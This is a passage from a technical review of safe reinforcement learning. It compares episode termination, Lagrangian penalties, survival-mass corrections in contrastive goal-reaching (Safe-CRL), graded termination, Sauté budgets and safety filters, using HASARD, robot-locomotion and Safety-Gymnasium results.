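A zero budget does give the agent a reason to leave the vials alone. In the simple multiplier update from the worked example, with a step size of 0.01, an average cost of 5 leaves the multiplier unchanged when the budget is 5. With a budget of zero, the same behaviour raises the multiplier by 0.05 per episode, or by 50 after 1,000 episodes. At a multiplier of 50, a 2 per cent risk of a decoy that costs 1 cancels the reward of 1 from a vial. If a violation ended the episode at a cost of 1, the multiplier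 would rise by at most 0.01 per episode, so termination would slow this process unless the hard setting's higher costs offset the effect.

Results from the soft setting support this explanation. At Level 2 of Remedy Rush, PPO with the cost subtracted from its reward earned 0.01 at a cost of 0.03, while plain PPO earned 61.9. At Level 3, the penalized agent again earned 0.01. This matches the score in the hard setting, even though violations did not end the episode. A penalty that is large relative to the available reward is evidently enough to make an agent stop pursuing the task.

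An agent can recover from this over-caution if the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty per unit of cost, can fall. The project page describes an agent trained with PPOPID, a variant of the Lagrangian method that adjusts the multiplier more responsively. The agent first found a policy with high reward and high cost, then stopped moving to avoid penalties, and later improved its strategy within the budget. With an ordinary multiplier and a positive budget, an agent that stands still has a cost below the budget, so the multiplier falls until the reward for moving outweighs the penalty again. With a budget of zero, the cost of standing still equals the budget, so the multiplier stays the same.

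### Heavy weapons and plain PPO

Plain PPO allows a cleaner comparison because it receives no cost signal. The budget, multiplier and size of the costs cannot affect it, so any change in its behaviour between the two settings must come from the game itself.

In the soft version of Armament Burden at Level 1, plain PPO had an average cost of 109, more than twice the budget. In the hard version, an agent that exceeds its carrying capacity loses everything it is carrying. *HASARD* reports that plain PPO then learned to avoid heavy weapons. This is direct evidence that a consequence in the reward channel can teach an agent safe-looking behaviour even when the agent has no information about safety.

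The evidence concerns lost progress rather than termination, but the two penalties have a similar flaw. Suppose each weapon is worth 1 on delivery. An agent that carries three and picks up one too many loses 3, whereas an agent that overloads itself with a single very heavy weapon loses nothing it already had. This penalty depends on how much the agent has collected, just as the implicit penalty from termination depends on how much it could still earn, and neither depends on how dangerous the overload is. If a designer moved the agent to a warehouse where overloading strained a robot's motors but forfeited nothing, further training on reward alone could lead the agent to overload itself again.

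One advantage of forfeiture over termination is that the agent keeps playing. It can return for lighter weapons within the same episode, and the training data include what happens after the mistake.

Avoiding heavy weapons may also be a good way to earn reward. In the soft setting at Level 1, the method of Yu and colleagues earned 19.5 at a cost of 12.8, about twice plain PPO's reward of 9.7 at roughly an eighth of its cost. At Level 2, even PPO with the cost subtracted earned more than plain PPO, 7.6 against 4.2, at a cost of 6 instead of 100. Plain PPO had evidently not found the best policy, and a high reward did not require frequent overloading. In the hard setting, plain PPO may therefore have learned something about the task, as well as the limit, from the threat of forfeiture.

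### How to isolate termination

An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the game, the rewards, the cost of each violation and the budget fixed, and changing only what follows the first violation:

- **Continue:** the episode goes on as normal.
- **Terminate:** the episode ends, and the algorithm sets the value of what follows to zero.
- **Stop the reward:** the episode goes on, but the agent earns nothing more.
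- **Reset only:** the simulator starts a new episode, but the algorithm still bootstraps from the state after the violation.

An agent whose reward stops after a violation loses the same future reward as one whose episode ends, but it still collects data after the violation. Comparing these two conditions would therefore measure the effect of the missing data, while comparing continuing as normal with continuing without reward would measure the effect of the implicit penalty. When the reward stops, the agent must be able to observe that it has already committed a violation.

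Resetting the episode after a violation without setting the value of the future to zero removes the data that would have followed but keeps the expected reward. However, this is the least reliable condition because it depends on bootstrapped values.

Each condition should be run with plain PPO and with Lagrangian PPO at a budget of zero. A budget of 5 or 50 would make the comparison unfair for the Lagrangian agents, because they may never exceed it if the first violation ends the episode. All agents should train for the same number of game steps rather than episodes, since termination makes episodes shorter. In the final test, every agent should keep playing after a violation so that the experimenters can compare reward before the first violation and over the full episode.

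The speed-limit comparison of early-terminated and Lagrangian PPO, both with a cost limit of 25, is closer to this experiment than HASARD is. Yu and colleagues report average reward and cost, in that order, for three more robots.

| Robot | Lagrangian PPO | Early-terminated PPO |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 962 / 14.0 | 1,643 / 0.8 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,940 / 18.7 | 2,447 / 3.5 |
| Two-legged walker | 2,982 / 13.5 | 2,196 / 7.6 |

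Termination lowered the reward for two robots and raised it for the hopper. The hopper's results were also much more consistent, with a standard deviation over five runs of 2.6 with termination and 753 with the multiplier. None of the robots trained with termination stopped moving. Agents can therefore keep moving despite early termination when some cost is allowed and good behaviour still earns plenty of reward. Because this comparison replaces the multiplier with termination, it doesn't test what happens when a designer adds termination to a Lagrangian agent, as in HASARD's hard setting.

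### Shrinking the budget gradually

*HASARD* suggests that agents might cope better with hard constraints if training began with a looser budget and gradually tightened it, so that they could learn the task before every mistake became unacceptable.

Shrinking the budget would change little if the first violation still ended the episode, because a larger budget would not constrain the agent. The designer would also have to relax the stopping rule, for example by ending an episode of Volcanic Venture only once its total cost passed 50, and then lowering that limit towards zero.

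This proposal does not seem to have been tested in *HASARD*'s hard setting. Yu and colleagues, who kept the average cost within the budget in all 18 combinations of task and level, used only the soft budgets. *Safety Modulation* (2025) shrinks a cost budget during training, partly because early cost predictions are inaccurate and partly to stop an agent from settling in a safe region before it has explored enough. The budget starts at a multiple of the target, such as 50 for a target of 25, and falls linearly to the target. This formula cannot introduce a hard constraint gradually, because the target would be zero and any multiple of zero is zero. A designer would have to choose the starting budget separately.

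*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) provides a closer test, with a final cost budget of zero. An episode earns its reward only if its total cost stays within the current budget. During training, the method chooses the smallest budget at which the agent's recent episodes would still have earned an average reward of at least 0.5, so the budget shrinks only as fast as the agent improves.

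One test problem is a binary tree in which the agent turns left or right 12 times to reach one of 4,096 end points. Costs rise from left to right, and only the leftmost end point has a cost of zero. An agent that turns at random and trains on the zero budget from the start needs 4,096 episodes on average to earn its first reward. With a gradual budget, any end point in the left half counts as a success at first, so the agent quickly learns to turn left at the first junction. The budget then tightens so that the agent learns the next turn.

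Tzannetos and colleagues prove that the number of episodes their method needs grows roughly with the cube of the tree's depth, whereas the number direct training needs doubles with each extra level. At 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives about 2,750 episodes for 12 levels, modestly fewer than direct training needs. For 20 levels it gives about 12,400, while direct training needs more than a million.

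The guarantee is weaker than these figures suggest. For 12 levels, it is only that the agent will turn left at least 85 per cent of the time at each junction on the correct path. An agent that barely met this standard would reach the safe end point in 13 per cent of episodes and exceed the budget in the rest. That is a far better starting point for further training than one success in 4,096, but it does not come close to satisfying a hard constraint.

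In the experiments, which also included grids with lava, agents whose budget was tightened gradually did better under the zero budget than agents trained on it from the start. The method also helped a language model solve maths problems within a strict limit on answer length. The model answered correctly within the limit 72 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 to 62 per cent for a model trained on the final limit throughout.

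These agents had no multiplier, and when they exceeded the budget they lost their reward but the episode continued. The experiments therefore support gradual tightening as a remedy for rewards that are too rare to learn from. They do not test whether it would prevent the over-caution that a rising multiplier can cause.

The project page reports a related result for the soft setting. Training agents on all three difficulty levels, from easiest to hardest, instead of only on Level 3 nearly tripled the final Level 3 reward in Remedy Rush and raised it by 33 per cent in Collateral Damage, with the same total amount of training and a similar safety cost. In Collateral Damage, agents trained only on Level 3 had become too conservative. In Remedy Rush, darkness was part of the problem. Agents trained only on Level 3 moved during brief periods of light, while the others had learned on an easier level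 to look for night-vision goggles.

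## Learning to reach goals when failure is signalled only by termination

In HASARD's hard setting, plain PPO learned to avoid heavy weapons without a cost signal, because overloading reduced its reward. Contrastive reinforcement learning uses neither a cost signal nor a reward function. The designer gives the agent goals, such as positions to walk to, and the agent learns from records of where its actions led. If a fall or collision ends the episode, that ending is the agent's only information about safety. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026; a different team from MetaDrive's) shows that the standard method loses much of this information and derives a way to restore it.

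### Learning from states the agent has reached

Suppose a robot tries to walk to a spot five metres ahead but ends up two metres to its left. The attempt can still serve as an example of how to get two metres to the left. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2024) describes relabelling attempts with the outcomes they reached as a basic way for agents to learn to reach goals without rewards.

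Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a complete algorithm with two neural networks. The critic scores how well an action in a given state suits a goal, and the actor chooses the actions. To build a training example, the algorithm takes a state and action from stored experience and uses a later state from the same episode as the goal. It looks h steps ahead with probability

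q(h) = (1 − γ)γʰ⁻¹

At γ = 0.99 the goal lies 100 steps ahead on average, though nearer states are more likely. Goals from other examples in the same batch serve as wrong answers, and the critic learns to score the state that really followed above the rest. In a common version, the loss for one example is

−log(e^(score of the right goal) / sum of e^(score) over all goals in the batch)

With three goals in the batch, a score of 2 for the right goal and 0 for the others gives a fraction of 0.79 and a loss of 0.24. Raising the right goal's score to 4 cuts the loss to 0.04.

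With enough training, and some calibration to make actions comparable, the score approaches the logarithm of a ratio, which is how often a goal follows this action divided by how often it appears among all stored goals. If a doorway makes up 2 per cent of the sampled futures after a left turn but 0.5 per cent of all stored goals, the ratio is 4 and the score is about 1.4. The actor learns to choose the action with the highest score for its current goal.

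Eysenbach and colleagues prove that these scores correspond to a value, the discounted share of the future that the agent spends at the goal. Their proof assumes infinitely long episodes, so failure never ends an episode early.

The method became more prominent when *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) applied it with networks of up to 1,024 layers instead of the usual two to five. Deeper networks improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task. A simulated humanoid with four-layer networks fell over or threw itself at the target, while one with 16-layer networks walked there upright.

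### How rescaling hides a failure

If a failure ends the episode after L more steps, the algorithm can only choose goals from those L states. Their original probabilities add up to

Z = (1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γᴸ⁻¹) = 1 − γᴸ

Li and colleagues call this sum, Z, the survival mass. The remainder, γᴸ, is the share of the discounted future that the failure removed. The algorithm needs probabilities that add up to 1, so it divides each one by Z, which increases them more when the episode is shorter.

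| Steps before failure | Survival mass at γ = 0.99 | Inflation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.096 | 10.5 times |
| 100 | 0.634 | 1.6 times |
| 500 | 0.993 | 1.0 times |

Suppose one robot lunges at its goal and falls after 10 steps, while another approaches carefully and falls after 500. Before falling, each spends half of its discounted time at the goal. The true values are 0.048 for lunging and 0.497 for the careful approach, but both become 0.5 after rescaling, so training the actor on the rescaled values does not favor the careful approach.

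An ordinary algorithm would avoid this mistake because of the implicit penalty. With a reward of 1 per step, it would assign a value of 9.6 to the 10 remaining steps and 99.3 to the 500. Rescaling removes that penalty, but the agent still loses the data that would have followed the failure.

Li and colleagues describe two resulting problems. They call the first catastrophic failure bootstrapping, which is unrelated to bootstrapping from value estimates. Early in training, most stored episodes are short and end in failure. Rescaling gives these episodes as much weight as long ones, so the agent learns to repeat them and fills its memory with more short, failed episodes.

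The second problem is unsustainable goal reaching, in which the agent reaches the goal and then crashes or falls. Bohlinger and Peters (2026) report a case that fits this description in *ChronoSRL*. They used two contrastive methods to train a four-legged robot to move at a commanded velocity. Its episodes ended within about 40 steps because the robot had learned to fall in the commanded direction.

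An agent can also fall on arrival because its objective places no value on anything that happens afterwards. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to minimize the time until it first reached its goal. It reached the goal in every test but spent almost no time there, because it lunged at full speed and collapsed. Given that objective, restoring the survival mass would not have fixed the problem. When they required the humanoid to stay at the goal for 32 consecutive steps, it slowed down as it approached and spent nearly 600 of 1,000 steps there.

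### Separating survival from arrival

If the same action can lead to different outcomes, its survival mass is the average of 1 − γᴸ over the possible futures. The true value of an action for a goal is then a product:

value = survival mass × share of the surviving future spent at the goal

The first factor measures whether the agent survives, and the second whether it reaches the goal. The standard method estimates only the second, and it distorts that estimate by giving too much weight to short futures.

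Suppose an action leads half the time to 10 steps at goal A and half the time to 500 steps at goal B, each followed by a fall. The table shows each goal's value under each calculation.

| | Goal A | Goal B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard method | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Critic weighted by survival mass | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| True value | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Li and colleagues make two corrections in a method called Safe-CRL. They first multiply the critic's loss for each example by 1 − γᴸ, so a state 10 steps before a failure has a weight of 0.096 instead of 1. This gives the right proportions between the goals, but the total is still 1 instead of the action's survival mass, 0.54.

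They restore the missing factor by adding its logarithm to the score that the actor maximizes:

corrected score = critic's score + log Z

Log Z is −2.35 for the lunging robot and −0.007 for the careful one. Their scores were equal before, and the difference of 2.34 restores the tenfold gap between their true values.

The agent has to estimate the survival mass Z for actions whose outcome it does not yet know, so a small third network learns to predict Z from the failure signal alone. For each stored action, the algorithm draws a number of steps from q(h) and labels the example 1 if the agent was still going after that many steps, or 0 if it had failed. The average label equals Z, so the network can learn it as an ordinary yes-or-no prediction.

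Li and colleagues considered treating failure as another state the agent could reach, which would also preserve the missing mass. They rejected this because a designer would never command the agent to fail, and because so many examples would share this outcome that the critic's wrong answers would need special handling.

The product fixes the weight on log Z at 1, so the designer does not have to guess it, as they would a terminal penalty, or adjust it during training, as they would a Lagrangian multiplier. This weight correctly values time at the goal, but it may not give the level of safety the designer wants. If a safe action has a survival mass of 0.9 and a goal share of 0.2, its value is 0.18. A riskier action with a survival mass of 0.5 and a goal share of 0.4 has a value of 0.20, so the actor prefers it. With a weight of 5, the safe action would have a much higher value than the risky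 one.

The method therefore gives the designer a separate estimate of survival, which a single value cannot provide, but the actor still trades survival against reaching the goal. Li and colleagues tried weights of 0.2, 1 and 5. Higher weights generally lengthened survival, but their effect on goal reaching varied between tasks.

### Twelve tasks with and without the corrections

Li and colleagues compared the standard and corrected methods on 12 simulated tasks. In two, adapted from Safety-Gymnasium, a point or car robot has to reach a series of goals, and entering any obstacle or hazard ends the episode. In the other ten, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid has to reach a fixed goal and stay there. The episode ends if the robot falls or, in the four tasks with pitfalls, enters one. The researchers made the ground slippery and weakened the humanoid's joints to make failures more common.

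Both methods used networks of the same size, with 64 layers for the ant and humanoid and eight for the simpler robots. The table shows averages over five training runs for six of the tasks, with the standard method first. Time at goal and survival time are measured in steps, up to a maximum of 1,000. Goal coverage is the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal at least once.

| Task | Time at goal | Survival time | Goal coverage |
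|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant, open ground | 277 → 684 | 422 → 911 | 87% → 81% |
| Ant, H-shaped maze | 391 → 413 | 587 → 796 | 58% → 54% |
| Ant, big maze | 122 → 371 | 300 → 768 | 62% → 52% |
| Humanoid, open ground | 22 → 266 | 146 → 386 | 61% → 79% |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 0.6 → 200 | 130 → 374 | 6% → 32% |
| Humanoid, big pitfall course | 8 → 474 | 112 → 647 | 31% → 67% |

Average time at goal and survival time rose in all 12 tasks. Dividing time at goal by goal coverage shows how long the robots stayed at a goal after reaching it. On open ground, this figure rose from about 36 to 339 steps for the humanoid and from 317 to 844 for the ant. The standard ant was already good at reaching goals, so nearly all its improvement came from staying upright afterwards.

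Goal coverage rose in seven tasks, but in five others, all with the ant, the corrected agent reached fewer goals. Li and colleagues point out that time at goal still rose in those five, so the gains did not come simply from giving up on goals. A designer who only needed the robot to touch each goal once might still prefer the standard method in the big maze.

In the H-shaped maze, the corrected ant survived about 200 steps longer but reached slightly fewer goals. Time at goal, which depends on both arrival and survival, barely changed, as the difference of 22 steps is well within the variation between training runs. The separate measures matter because the two methods would look equivalent if judged by time at goal alone.

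Despite its name, the "safe" method is also only relatively safe. The corrected humanoid survived an average of 386 steps on open ground. Episodes are capped at 1,000 steps, so at least 61 per cent of them must have ended in a fall. The ant averaged 911 steps, which implies failures in at least 9 per cent of its episodes.

In the two tasks with a series of goals, the corrections had a smaller effect. Survival time rose by 14 per cent for the point robot and 18 per cent for the car. When the experimenters kept the goal fixed instead of moving it after each success, the gains fell to 5 and 2 per cent. Li and colleagues argue that failure matters more when the robot has to keep travelling, because it then loses more future chances to reach goals.

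### Which correction matters

Another experiment tested the corrections separately, with three training runs per method and smaller networks. The table gives time at goal, then survival time.

| Method | Humanoid, open ground | Ant, hardest pitfall course |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 14 / 114 | 99 / 381 |
| Weighted critic only | 28 / 146 | 113 / 411 |
| Log Z only | 289 / 397 | 271 / 723 |
| Both | 297 / 413 | 313 / 788 |

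Adding log Z to the actor's score accounts for most of the improvement, which suggests that the main problem was the missing implicit penalty. If the excess weight on short episodes in the critic's training were the main reason the humanoid kept falling, weighting the critic should have helped much more. The actor's failure to distinguish short futures from long ones could still have kept the humanoid in the same cycle.

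The corrections increased average training time by only 2.8 per cent. In a separate comparison on the ant and humanoid tasks, the corrected method with eight layers did at least as well as the standard one with 64. Learning the survival mass by bootstrapping gave mixed results and was much worse for the car and for the humanoid on open ground.

### Time limits and costs that do not end the episode

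The two corrections treat the future beyond a time limit differently. Suppose a robot is at step 990 of 1,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of falling at each step. The critic's weight counts only the 10 recorded steps, so if the robot reaches the limit, this example gets a weight of 0.096, the same as if the robot had fallen at that point. The network that estimates Z treats everything beyond the limit as survived, so its labels average 0.91, whereas the true survival mass is 0.50. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can be too high. The error is small when the robot is far from the limit, because most of the discounted future then comes before the limit.

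*ChronoSRL* avoids this problem with a network that predicts whether the agent will be at the goal at each future step. If the agent falls, the method records zeros for the rest of a 1,000-step window. If the episode times out, it leaves the remaining steps blank, which distinguishes truncation from termination. Without this network, the humanoid often fell after reaching the goal and spent about 40 per cent less time there. The method also gives the prediction more weight when more episodes end in failure, whereas the implicit penalty is weakest when failures are frequent.

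Li and colleagues also state that their method does not address safety costs that do not end the episode. A robot that brushes a vase and carries on produces no failure signal, so its survival mass stays the same. The signal cannot reflect severity either, because every failure produces the same label.

Bohlinger and Peters offer one way to include running costs, by counting a costly step as more than one step:

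adjusted time = actual time + λ × total cost

With λ = 5 and a cost of 1 for each step in a hazard, a 100-step route with 20 hazardous steps would count as 200 steps, so a safe detour of 150 steps would be better. They used the formula to encourage smooth movement and other desirable habits in robots, and did not test it on hazards. The designer also has to choose λ, which brings back the difficulty of setting a fixed penalty.

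### Terminations within a team

When several agents work together, one of them can drop out while the others continue. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics*, use these losses to build a safety signal separate from the team's reward. They define the vulnerability of a state as

B(s) = agents dead at s + γ_B × B(s′)

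The recursion for B has the same form as the one for values, with dead agents in place of reward. With γ_B = 0.5, a death three steps ahead counts an eighth as much as one now. Training penalizes the team whenever B does not decrease fast enough from one state to the next.

The algorithm computes one change to the team's policy from the reward and another from the safety signal. If the two changes conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other, then averages what is left. The designer therefore does not include deaths in the reward, although weighting the two signals equally is still a choice.

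Hazra and colleagues tested the method on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II and on groups of ten cars in MetaDrive. In StarCraft, teams trained with the method won more often than those trained with competing methods on the harder maps, but on the easy maps it improved only "marginally" on its base algorithm. The StarCraft results measure battles won, so they are better evidence that the signal helps a team do its task than that it keeps agents alive.

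In MetaDrive, a car was removed if it crashed or left the road, and the experimenters used these removals even though the simulator provides a separate cost. Training episodes continued until more than half the cars were gone, so the data included what happened to the team after the first crash. In evaluation, the first removal ended the episode for all ten cars, so the team's total reward again depended on both how it drove and when it first failed.

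## Responding to a violation without ending the episode

When an agent breaks a safety rule, a designer can respond without ending the episode. The simplest option is to freeze the agent. In *LOCU* (2026), which trains walking robots under several constraints at once, a robot that falls keeps the same state and reward on every step until the time limit. This is meant to stop early endings from "confounding constraint evaluation".

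Freezing gives every episode the same length, but a fall still determines the reward for all the remaining steps. The reward in these tasks is mainly a penalty for missing a commanded velocity. A robot that falls while its velocity is almost right could therefore receive a penalty near zero for the rest of the episode, which may be smaller than the penalty it would have received by walking. Only the separate constraints on balance and height then discourage the fall.

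Other designs cut future reward according to the size of the violation, replace the reward once a budget runs out, or correct the action before the violation happens.

### Cutting reward in proportion to the violation

*CaT* applies termination by degrees. Its robot, a light four-legged machine called Solo-12, has to walk at a commanded velocity while staying within more than 60 limits on joint torque, contact force, posture and similar quantities. At each step, the algorithm calculates

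δ = maxᵢ [pᵢ × min(cᵢ / mᵢ, 1)]

- cᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or zero if it is within the limit.
- mᵢ is a running average of the largest excess in each batch of training data.
- pᵢ is the largest share of reward that limit i can remove.

The paper defines δ as a probability of termination, but the algorithm simply uses it as a fraction. The learning target becomes

(1 − δ)(r + γV(s′))

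Suppose a knee joint applies a torque of 3.6 newton metres, which is 0.6 over Solo-12's limit of 3. If m is 1.2 and p is 0.25, then δ = 0.25 × (0.6 / 1.2) = 0.125, and the robot loses an eighth of its reward from that step onward. If it also breaks a speed limit with a δ of 0.1, it still loses an eighth, because only the largest δ counts.

After each batch, the algorithm updates the running average:

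m ← τm + (1 − τ) × (largest excess in the batch)

Here τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly m changes. As the robots improve, m falls and small violations matter more. If m drops to 0.6, the same knee torque gives a δ of 0.25. The drawback is that δ measures a violation relative to the robots' recent behaviour, not the harm it could do. Each batch contains about 98,000 steps from 4,096 simulated robots, and the worst excess in the batch affects the penalty for every robot.

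The loss still depends on how much reward lies ahead. With δ at 0.125, the skilled robot from the earlier examples, which earns 1 per step, loses 12.5, while the weak robot, which earns 0.1 per step, loses 1.25 for the same torque. If the excess torque brings 20 more reward than an ordinary step, both robots gain from using it. At δ = 0.25, the skilled robot would get 90 instead of 100, so it stops using excess torque, but the weak robot would get 22.5 instead of 10, so it continues.

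### Training and testing the walking robot

*CaT* predicts that all-or-nothing termination would make robots too cautious to explore and teach them nothing about recovery. Graded cuts reward recovery. For example, if the excess torque falls from 0.6 to 0.3, δ halves.

They tested this in simulation on flat ground, with four training runs per method. N-P3O is a version of PPO that penalizes constraint violations.

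| Method | Reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any violation removes all reward | 0 | – |
| Graded cuts, with every p set to 1 | 0 | – |
| N-P3O | 593 | 8% |
| Graded cuts, with lower p for most limits | 683 | 0.5% |

The paper suggests that all-or-nothing termination failed because an untrained robot probably breaks at least one limit on every step. The robots also learned nothing with graded termination when every p was 1. In the successful version, only collisions and hard footfalls had a p of 1. For the other limits, p rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robots could learn to walk while the penalties for violations were still small.

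The researchers based the all-or-nothing version on the method of Sun and colleagues, but made it harsher. It removes the reward for the violating step and all later reward, whereas Sun and colleagues keep that step's reward and add the terminal reward r_e. Many of the limits also concern style, such as the angle of the hips. The result is good evidence against ending an episode when any of 60 limits is violated, but weaker evidence against ending it only when one of a few serious limits is violated.

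The researchers then ran their trained policies on a real Solo-12, which had to cross stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. It succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time.

Another version of the method made the task a constraint, so that straying too far from the commanded velocity also cut future reward. This meant that δ mixed task failure with unsafe behaviour. Success rose to 91 per cent, but time over the torque limit rose to 1.7 per cent. The researchers suggest that this version explored more unsafe behaviour in order to meet the task constraint. The maximum in the formula may also have contributed, because a robot already losing 20 per cent of its reward for walking too slowly loses nothing more for a torque violation that would remove 15 per cent on its own.

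### Negative rewards and constant bonuses

Scaling down a negative reward makes it less negative, so a violation can increase the reward. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, examined this problem while training a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to work in lunar gravity. Designers often subtract a penalty for power use, and a robot that breaks a torque limit usually uses more power. If a step receives 1 for the task and loses 1.4 for power, its reward is −0.4, and a violation with a δ of 0.25 raises it to −0.3.

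Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore recommend making every part of the reward non-negative. Instead of penalizing power, they give a bonus that is largest when power use is zero:

bonus = e^(−power / μ)

where μ sets how quickly the bonus shrinks. Their argument against penalties is too broad, because the cut reduces the task reward by the same proportion. As long as r + γV(s′) is positive, a larger δ always lowers the learning target, even if the reward contains penalties. But a designer can seldom check that sum in every state, so non-negative rewards are a sensible precaution.

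They also describe the limits with a p below 1 as strong preferences rather than guarantees, because a robot can still gain by breaking them. In their simulations, training with constraints cut the time spent over these limits by up to a factor of ten.

Making rewards positive also changes how strongly the agent avoids violations. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) analyse graded termination and prove that adding a constant κ to every reward adds κ times the survival mass to the agent's objective, when returns are scaled by 1 − γ. The constant therefore works like an alive bonus. If κ is 1 and δ is 0.25, the weak robot gets 97.5 by committing the violation that brings 20 extra reward and 110 by avoiding it, so it stops committing the violation.

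Graded termination does not enforce a cost budget either. Suppose each unit of cost multiplies future reward by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. After a total cost of 25, only 0.7 per cent of later reward remains. Another 25 units can remove at most that 0.7 per cent, so the return is nearly the same whether the total cost is 25 or 50.

In Safety-Gymnasium, Milosevic and colleagues had to add a constant to the rewards because some were negative. On a task where a car presses buttons, one version of their method either exceeded the cost limit or earned little reward, depending on how strongly violations cut the reward. For such tasks, they recommend methods that track cumulative cost.

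### Replacing the reward when the budget runs out

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, do track it. They include the remaining budget, z, in the state. It starts at the full budget d and falls by the cost c of each step:

z′ = z − c

The agent observes its remaining safety budget, z. With a budget of 25, an agent that has spent 10 steps in a hazard sees that it has 15 left. The agent receives the normal reward while z is at least zero. Once z is negative, it receives a fixed low reward, −n, on every remaining step. The designer only has to change the environment, so any standard algorithm can train the agent.

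If n were infinite, the best policy would stay within the budget with probability one, because any chance of exceeding it would make the expected return infinitely bad. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite case as n grows. With a finite n, an agent may still accept a small risk of exceeding the budget if the reward is high enough.

The episode continues after the budget runs out, but costs are never negative, so the budget cannot recover and every later action earns −n. The agent therefore has no reason to leave the hazard. For the learning algorithm, this is equivalent to ending the episode with a terminal reward equal to the discounted sum of the later penalties.

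With n = 0 and no time limit, the loss equals the implicit penalty from termination. With n = 1, the skilled robot loses 198 and the weak robot loses 108.9. The low reward must also be below what the agent normally earns, or the agent gains by exhausting its budget. The published implementation avoids this by assuming that the lowest normal reward is zero. It also uses a different value of n in some environments.

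### Average safety and safety in every episode

In one experiment, a point-shaped robot in a modified Safety Gym environment had to reach a goal near an unsafe region, with a cost budget of 20. The table gives results from the training data. A tenth of each method's episodes had a cost at or above the figure in the last column.

| Method | Return | Average cost | 90th percentile of cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
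| TRPO, no constraint | 2.89 | 16.2 | 52 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 2.96 | 19.2 | 52 |
| CPO | 2.93 | 17.9 | 52 |
| TRPO with the Sauté method | 2.77 | 0.2 | 0 |

The Lagrangian agent met the budget on average but far exceeded it in at least a tenth of its episodes. The Sauté agent had no cost in about 99 per cent of episodes and earned only 6 per cent less reward than the Lagrangian agent. It did not achieve safety with probability one, and its few unsafe episodes had an average cost of roughly 19 or more.

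This comparison is better evidence about the two kinds of constraint than about the algorithms. Sootla and colleagues set the budget near the unconstrained agent's average cost, so an agent could meet the average constraint with almost no change in behaviour. They also tuned the Sauté agent's settings for this task but left the other methods at their defaults.

Another experiment tested different values of n on a double pendulum that the agent had to balance within a cost budget of 40. Even at n = 0, 95 per cent of test episodes had a cost below 39.7, although a few exceeded the budget. Each step of balancing earned reward, so losing future reward was already a strong deterrent. The average return was highest at n = 1,000. It was lower at n = 100,000, which the paper attributes to numerical problems from very large penalties.

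Letting the agent observe its remaining budget also helped. Without this information, it balanced the pendulum less well and left much of the budget unspent, apparently because it could not tell how much was left. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 could adapt to a new budget at test time without further training.

The confound remains in the training return. With a budget of zero and n = 0, the fast but unsafe robot and the slow but safe one from the earlier example would again have equal training returns. The designer can avoid this in evaluation by recording the original reward, as Sootla and colleagues do. But that record may underestimate the fast robot's skill, because nothing in training rewards it for continuing the task after a violation. To measure its skill, the designer could restore the budget in the robot's observation after each violation.

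### Correcting actions before they cause a violation

Safety filters, like the one Hunt and colleagues used, act before a violation happens. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* introduced an influential early version in 2018. Before training the policy, the researchers collected 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task and used them to train a model of how an action changes a safety measurement, such as the position of a ball between two walls. The model assumes that the change is proportional to the action a:

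next measurement ≈ x + g·a

where x is the current measurement and g, which depends on the state, is how strongly the action affects it. The filter makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the predicted measurement within its limit. Suppose a ball is at 0.85, its limit is 0.9 and g is 0.1. If the policy proposes a velocity of 1, the model predicts a position of 0.95. The filter reduces the velocity to 0.5, which brings the ball exactly to 0.9.

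The researchers tested the filter on two ball tasks and two spaceship tasks, with ten training runs for each. Frequent terminations hindered learning without the filter. Agents with the filter had no violations in the evaluation episodes run throughout training, and they learned much faster. In the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the filter learned a useful policy.

The count of zero violations excludes the random episodes used to train the filter, some of which may have ended in violations. The filter also assumes that at most one limit matters at a time. It checks only one step ahead, and a spaceship with momentum cannot stop at once, so the researchers had to make it intervene some distance before the walls.

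### When filtering preserves the best safe policy

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that a perfect filter does not limit how well an agent can eventually perform, although many researchers have assumed that filters do. Their proof uses the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. A car that is five metres from a wall but moving too fast to stop is outside this set, even though it has not crashed yet.

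A perfect filter meets two conditions:

- It always returns an action that is certain to keep the agent inside the safe set.
- It never changes an action that already does so.

Suppose a car can brake for a value of 5, steer around an obstacle for a value of 8, or drive straight into it for a value of 20. A perfect filter blocks only driving straight, so the best remaining value is 8, which is also the value of the best safe policy. If an overcautious filter also blocked steering, the best value would be 5. The general proof uses the same reasoning, since choosing the best of all actions after perfect filtering is the same as choosing the best safe action.

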